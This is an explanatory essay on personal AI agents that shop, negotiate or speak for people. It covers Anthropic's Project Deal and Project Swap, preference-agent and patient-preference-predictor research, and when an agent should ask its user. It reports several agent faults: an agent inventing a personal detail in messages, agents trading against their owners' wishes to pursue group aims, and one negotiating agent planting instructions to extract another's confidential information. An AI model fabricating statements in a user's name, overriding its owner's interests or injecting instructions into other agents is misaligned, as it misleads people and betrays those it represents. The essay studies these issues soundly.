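In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

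The company also ran three other versions of the market at the same time and didn't reveal which one was real until the employees had completed a survey. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
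| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher (not significant) |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is even-handed | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model earned sellers or saved buyers more than a tenth of that. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. According to Anthropic, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which language models negotiated over real consumer products, reached similar conclusions about model size.

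People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the difference. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. The nearly identical fairness ratings are better evidence that people did not notice.

Price measures how well an agent bargains, which is only part of representing someone. One employee wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", and might have been happy to sell for less. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on what it paid or on how likely it was to sell.

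One Claude agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately, but admitted that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. The agent correctly predicted what he liked but not what he needed. More data on his purchases could make this error more likely, because a past snowboard purchase looks like evidence that he buys snowboards. The agent could probably have avoided the mistake by asking him a question before buying.

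Another agent, while arranging for two colleagues to share a day with a dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, but an agent that made things up when writing to Dina's landlord would be making false statements in her name.

Project Deal had no record of what people would have bought for themselves. Its sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), came closer to measuring that. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. They also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 of them correctly, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing.

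This is surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic says, but an agent with that record would often get its owner the wrong book. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. Some agents also had aims of their own. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes cooperative agents that accepted books their owners wanted less so that everyone would get one. Many owners might approve, but an agent should know whether its own owner would.

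### Why satisfaction is a poor test

Almost half the employees in Project Deal said they would pay for such a service. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain build agents to represent their views on home energy, to see whether enthusiasm for such agents reflects how accurately they represent people. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description and compared the agent's answers to three questions with their own. If the answers differed too much, the person's comments went into the description and the agent answered again.

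Ten of the 12 people later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and agents separately answered new questions, agreement between each person and their agent ranged from almost complete to almost none. The agents never took a neutral position, although the people sometimes did. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the electricity grid.

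Twelve people are too few to show how common such errors are, and people's own views on unfamiliar subjects can change from week to week. The study is more useful for explaining why satisfied users can be wrong. The participants had mostly seen their agents answer questions on which they had already corrected the agents. People also tend to accept general, flattering descriptions as specific to them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, and to value things more when they helped make them.

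Some participants shifted their views towards those of their agents. One had favoured electricity prices that vary by time of day, partly because they might discourage people from watching television all day. After reading the agent's warning that poorer households might struggle to shift their use, the participant decided that it had captured "everything that I would want". The participant may have learned something useful, but the agent had not predicted their original view.

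Satisfaction also depends on which of the agent's choices people see. If Dina's agent buys her a cheap, attractive lamp, she may be delighted even though she would never have bought one. She may also never find out that it ignored an appeal she would have answered.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Doctors usually ask relatives in this position to choose as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment.

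Researchers test how well relatives and other surrogates predict treatment choices by giving competent people hypothetical scenarios and asking the surrogates to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios, most of them about life-saving treatment. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues add that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, which is when their opinion matters most.

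*I Wish I Knew* reports that surrogates don't reliably predict a patient's wishes more accurately when the patient chose them as a representative or discussed end-of-life care with them. Such discussions mainly seem to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalized version called P4. They would fine-tune a language model on a patient's emails, blog posts, social media posts and past treatment decisions, and on answers to medical questionnaires if the patient had completed any. The model would train for longer on more relevant material.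 It would also estimate how certain the patient was and how much the patient would want the family involved.

The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and co-authors, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographics, another on data that medical records would probably contain, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than people's partners at predicting whether they would want resuscitation, with up to 70.6% accuracy. But if about 70% of people wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would be just as accurate.

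None of these models used a patient's own writing. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the version now in development learns what matters to people by taking them through structured scenarios. This method is much closer to asking people about their preferences than to reading their posts.

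A few relevant choices can help predict a person's other choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted a patient's treatment choices with about 70% accuracy after seeing examples of the patient's other choices. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

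*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a two-part argument against the proposal. If a patient's writing contains clear evidence about the treatment, the family can read it without a model. If it doesn't, training a model won't supply that evidence. The second part fits what we know about simulations, which do badly on subjects their data don't cover. The first part is less convincing, because a model might combine many weak clues that no relative has time to collect from 20 years of email. Experiments would have to show whether such clues exist.

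Other critics point out that a language model can change its answer when someone rewords the question, and that respecting a patient means understanding their reasons as well as guessing their choice. Earp and colleagues reply that wording affects people's answers too, and that researchers should compare predictors with real surrogates, not with a perfect one. They accept that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who never recovers. Even a patient who recovers may have changed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

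When a patient is in a coma, the alternative to a prediction that is right 70% of the time is to ask a relative, who is right about as often. Dina's agent can send her a message and ask what she wants.

### Choosing the decisions and the data

Someone building Dina's agent should therefore start by listing the decisions worth making without her. Reordering dog food is a good candidate because it happens often, she can return the bag, and past behaviour predicts frequent acts in stable settings fairly well. Moving house is a bad one for the opposite reasons. Prediction works best and errors do the least harm when decisions are frequent and reversible, though the research doesn't establish that an agent restricted to such decisions will serve its user well.

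Each permission also needs limits. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studies agents that receive a verbal description of the customer but no explicit numbers, because people may well delegate shopping this way. An agent that knows only that Dina is careful with money can't tell whether $80 is too much for a coat. The builder can ask her for a maximum price, which takes less time than inferring one from her posts.

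The next step is to collect data about the kinds of decisions the agent is allowed to make. For shopping, that means the person's past purchases, products she looked at and rejected, and a list of what she already owns. An interview can add her plans and the reasons for her choices. Evidence from several simulation studies and Project Swap supports using data relevant to the decision. Nobody has shown that adding a person's posts to these records improves an agent's purchases, but posts could alert the agent to changes it should ask her about.

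The agent must then turn the data into a probability. Under Cronbach's rule, it would start from what most people would choose and move away from that only as far as the evidence about Dina justifies. A language model may not be the best tool for this. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. When researchers fitted a small neural network to 20 of a person's choices, it predicted that person's other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also decline to decide. Language models given the same 20 examples in a prompt improved little or not at all. Whether simple models would also predict purchases better than language models is untested, but trying them takes little computing power.

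The probabilities also have to be calibrated. If the agent assigns an 80% chance to each of 100 purchases, Dina should want about 80 of them. An overconfident agent would make purchases it should have asked her about first.

### When to act and when to ask

Let p be the chance that Dina wants the action. If the agent goes ahead without asking, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a mistake

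Asking avoids the mistake but takes some of her time and attention. If she answers accurately, the agent should ask whenever the expected loss from acting without asking is greater than the burden of a question, provided she could gain enough from the action to make the question worthwhile. Suppose answering a question is as bad for her as losing 50 cents.

| Decision | Chance she wants it | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | What to do |
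|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual dog food | 97% | $5 | $0.15 | Act |
| Give $60 to the shelter | 80% | $60 | $12.00 | Ask |
| Pay a deposit on a flat | 99% | $2,000 | $20.00 | Ask |
| Start a magazine subscription | 2% | $10 | $9.80 | Ignore it |

The subscription isn't worth asking her about, because even if she would gain $10 from it when she wanted it, asking would gain her only 20 cents on average.

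By this formula, an agent that is right 70% of the time should act alone only if a mistake would be less than 3.3 times as bad as having to ask a question. Many of the predictions in the studies of simulations and patients were about that accurate or worse. The agent should automate the decisions it is much surer about, such as the dog food.

This rule is ordinary decision theory, and no trial has shown that it makes users of personal agents better off. The burden of answering a question also varies between people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. Too many questions could lead Dina to approve everything without reading. Asking people about their intentions can also change what they do, so a question about giving may make her more likely to give.

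Anthropic is reportedly considering how often a negotiating agent should check with its user. All of Fell's participants initially wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission, though some could imagine allowing it more independence as it earned their trust. It makes sense for a builder to start with the same restriction and relax it as the user's trust grows.

Developers can infer from an agent's behaviour how heavily it weighs different bad outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, collect a model's probability estimates and its choices, then calculate the weights that would best explain those choices. For example, if Dina's agent stops asking her questions once it is 80% sure, it is treating a mistake as five times as bad as a question. She might think that ratio far too low for anything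 involving her savings.

### Learning from corrections

Corrections are valuable because they concern the decisions the agent makes, but the agent can generalise them too far. One of Fell's participants opposed a special energy tariff for poorer households, but the agent kept supporting it until its description included that objection. The agent then opposed another proposal involving such a tariff, on which the participant was neutral.

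If Dina cancels a takeaway order, she may not be hungry, may dislike the restaurant or may want to stop buying takeaways. The agent could ask which, and record how long the correction should last. It should also record choices she made before seeing its suggestion separately from suggestions she merely accepted. Otherwise it may mistake the effects of its own suggestions for her preferences, and become more confident as she pays less attention. These precautions are reasonable inferences from Fell's interviews, but they still need testing in agents that people use for months.

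### A test with real choices

Before the agent acts, it could spend three months making predictions that Dina doesn't see. Each time she faces a decision the agent would be allowed to make, it would record what it would do and how sure it is, and she would then decide for herself. The log must include offers she ignored, because a test that covers only purchases wouldn't penalize the agent for buying too much. Sixty orders of the same dog food should count as one kind of decision, or correct predictions about them will hide failures on other decisions.

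Her real choices then serve as the correct answers, and the agent has to beat two simple baselines. One makes the choice most people make in that situation. The other uses Dina's past choices, for instance by repeating what she did last time. As an invented example, suppose the log contains 90 small decisions, where a mistake costs $2, and ten large ones, where it costs $200, and a question again costs 50 cents.

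| Method | Small decisions right | Large decisions right | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's choice, never asks | 63 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 69% | $854 |
| Dina's past choices, never asks | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87% | $818 |
| Agent, never asks | 78 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 86% | $424 |
| Asks about everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | $50 |
| Agent, asks about large decisions | 78 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 88% | $29 |
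| Dina's past choices, asks about large decisions | 81 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 91% | $23 |

The agent is slightly less accurate than a simple rule that repeats Dina's past choices, but its mistakes cost about half as much. When both methods can ask her about large decisions, the rule costs less than the agent, so the agent isn't worth having. A developer who let only the agent ask questions would have missed this.

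Ten large decisions are too few to judge any method, since one lucky guess changes the total by $200. A proper trial would need many users, and should report results for unusual people separately because simulations tend to be least accurate for them. It should also have some users make the same choice twice, to show how much their own behaviour varies.

An agent tested on held-out choices scores better if it copies Dina's overspending, so the trial also needs to measure what she wants on reflection. A month later, the researchers could show her unlabeled pairs of outcomes, one from the agent and one from a simple competitor, and ask which she would rather have had. Employees in Project Deal similarly ranked the results of the four markets. Some pairs should include an outcome from an agent built from a stranger's data. If Dina likes those outcomes as much as her own agent's, her satisfaction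 depends little on the agent having learned from her data.

The agent also has to withstand other people's attempts to influence it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) concludes from shopping experiments that agents' choices are "easily bent by superficial cues". A tester could change a product's position on the page or add a badge, and see whether the agent's choice changes when Dina's wouldn't. 凤凰网 describes research by Michelle Vaccaro covering more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one agent planted instructions in its messages to try to trick another into revealing confidential information. A seller's agent could try the same thing to find out the highest price Dina would accept.

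Finally, the test should resemble the way Dina will use the agent. According to *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), interaction with a user changes the deals that agents reach and how they represent that user. In existing negotiation benchmarks, an agent acting for somebody gets only a description written beforehand, so good results may not carry over to an agent that Dina can interrupt.

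### Consent to the data and to the agent

Dina wrote her posts for friends and followers. A company could use them to build an agent that works for her, but the shelter could use the same posts to simulate her and find the appeal she is least able to refuse. Making her posts public doesn't mean she has agreed to either use.

Earp and colleagues would ideally obtain a patient's permission in advance, and otherwise ask the surrogate. They would also honour requests to leave material out, such as social media posts more than ten years old that no longer reflect the person's values. Their critics worry that private data could leak and that social media posts might not show the authentic person. Both concerns are hard to satisfy at once, because private emails may be more candid than public posts but are also more intrusive to collect.

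Most of Fell's participants preferred to give general consent, be told about each use and be able to opt out. They disagreed about whether they should be paid. Most would have shared more data to improve their agents, and some volunteered details about their health or past homelessness. A description that contains such details could help someone impersonate the person it describes, so it needs at least as much protection as the original data.

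An agent also needs authority to act, which is separate from permission to use someone's data. Anthropic has reportedly explored having users sign a document setting out an agent's task and rules. Dina's could list the accounts the agent may use, its spending limits, whether it may write to people in her name and when its authority ends. Signing it would not settle who pays for a mistake. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the legal and policy frameworks for models that make transactions on people's behalf did not yet exist.

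Dina can't consent for everyone in her posts. Her sister appears in many of them and may not want an agent to draw on her own divorce or debts. An interview makes this easier to avoid, because Dina can leave her sister out. Dina should also be able to withdraw her consent later. If the agent reads her posts from a file, the company can delete the file, but if the company has fine-tuned a model on the posts, it has to delete that model too.
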